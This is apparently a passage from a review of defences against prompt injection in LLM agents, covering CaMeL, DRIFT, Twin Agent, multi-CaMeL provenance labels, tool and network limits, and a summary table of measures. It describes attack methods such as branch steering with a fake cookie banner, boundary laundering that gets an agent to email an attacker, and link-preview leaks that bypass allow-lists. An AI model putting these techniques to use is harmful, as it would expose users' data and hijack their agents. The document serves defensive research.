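CaMeL does worst when an agent has to read something before it can know what to do next. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks of this kind, in which the agent also needs helpful instructions from outside text, such as a request to log in before checking out. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that took no actions would get the same result. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so AgentDojo overstates how useful CaMeL would be in open-ended work.

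More flexible systems do somewhat better. DRIFT starts from a plan but checks and adjusts it along the way. With DRIFT, the three commercial models in the comparison completed 30% to 37% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. Without a defence, the same models completed 52% to 60%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might write more flexible plans.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to anticipate what an agent might find on a computer screen. A planning model writes branches for cases such as a cookie banner or a failed click, and a reading model then identifies which case applies. Plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks.

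An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one attack, an advertisement looked like a cookie banner. The plan already had a step for closing such banners, so the agent followed that step, clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

*Twin Agent* (2026) drops the fixed plan and uses two agents. One can read outside text but has no privileged tools, and the other can use those tools but can't read the text directly. This suits programming, where an agent repeatedly runs commands and inspects the results. The agents still have to communicate, and it is hard to design a channel that carries enough useful information without also carrying an attack.

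### Labels that survive a handover

An agent can follow its own plan and still pass an attacker's words to another agent as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent on Slack. One agent reads the database, which contains an injection, and the coordinating agent pastes the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treats the whole request as coming from the user and adds a step that emails the attacker. All the successful attacks on CaMeL in the table above worked this way.

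Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends each request in two parts. The instruction can't contain anything that depends on a tool's output. Values from tools travel separately, with their provenance labels, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads them. The interpreter enforces this, so it doesn't depend on a model detecting the injection. No attack succeeded on any of the five models. The share of tasks completed fell from 73.2% to 66.0% on GPT-5.5 but stayed the same on Fable 5.

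This design would also address the delegation attacks described by He and colleagues, in which a subagent received a file's instructions as a user message. But multi-CaMeL has the same gaps in its labels as CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it only on teams in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent.

A harness could apply the same principle when it compresses a conversation, by summarising the user's words and the tool output separately and keeping each summary in its original role. A single mixed summary would need the label of its least trusted source, which is how *CaMeLoT* labels any value derived from several others. If the conversation included even one web page, the whole summary would count as untrusted, including the user's rule about nuts.

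The labels also have to be outside the text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a formal model in which the interpreter sets the tags, so a language model can't change them through what it writes. The multi-CaMeL results concern handovers between agents, and whether separate summaries would work as well has yet to be tested.

### Limits on tools and destinations

A model that follows a forged message still can't send an email if the harness gives it no email tool. OpenClaw advises owners to leave web tools off unless an agent needs them, run risky programs in a sandbox and keep passwords out of the agent's reach. These limits apply to every injection route, even when no filter recognises the forgery, but each one also removes something the user might want.

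OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the owner turns it on. OpenClaw also treats an empty list of permitted web addresses for file inputs as if no list had been set, so an owner who wants to block every address has to turn off fetching separately.

The harness can check each use of a tool instead of removing the tool. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter on incoming text with a program that allows each tool call, blocks it or asks a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack in their tests before it reached its goal, and it interrupted 1.00% of 899 harmless tool calls. They designed the defence for these attacks and warn against treating it as general protection. It also relies on people to reject the calls it refers to them.

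Checking the model's output can also work better than relying on the model to resist injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive automated attacker. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, although the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. An output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. These attacks were direct injections in a chat, but an agent that can make several web requests may be able to split a secret into pieces that a filter doesn't recognise.

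Limits on network destinations have to cover every program that makes requests. A list of permitted sites stopped all the leaks in one *Silent Egress* test, but a messaging app that previews the assistant's links would bypass it. In the lemon tart example, the cooking app could remove links to sites that the user hasn't mentioned. The model might still follow the notice, but the user wouldn't see the attacker's link. The filter would also remove some useful links, such as one to a better recipe.

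The table lists the main measures, the routes they cover and the evidence for them:

| Measure | Purpose | Routes it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch previews only on request | Fewer chances to fool the model | Automatic link previews | Follows from the design; no help when the user asks about the page |
| Clean special tokens and markers | Fewer mistakes | Fake structure in pages, emails and contacts | Blocking real tokens weakened attacks, but attackers found other spellings |
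| Give outside text the tool role | Fewer mistakes | Link previews and message pipelines | Necessary, but careful forgeries still fool recent models |
| Spotlighting | Fewer mistakes | Any text that the harness knows is from outside | Mixed results with fixed attacks; adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time |
| Random boundary markers | Fewer mistakes | Forged boundaries in text written beforehand | Sound in principle, but the model can still obey the text inside |
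| Reader without tools | Less harm | Pages, emails and files | The reader can't act, but its summary can carry an instruction |
| CaMeL | Less harm | Tool calls that an injection tries to add | At most 0.5% of fixed attacks succeeded; completed none of the open-ended tasks |
| Provenance labels between agents | Less harm | Delegation, and possibly compression | No successful attacks on five models; compression not tested |
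| Limits on tools and destinations | Less harm | All routes, if the limits cover every program | Strong results in small tests, some of them designed around known attacks |
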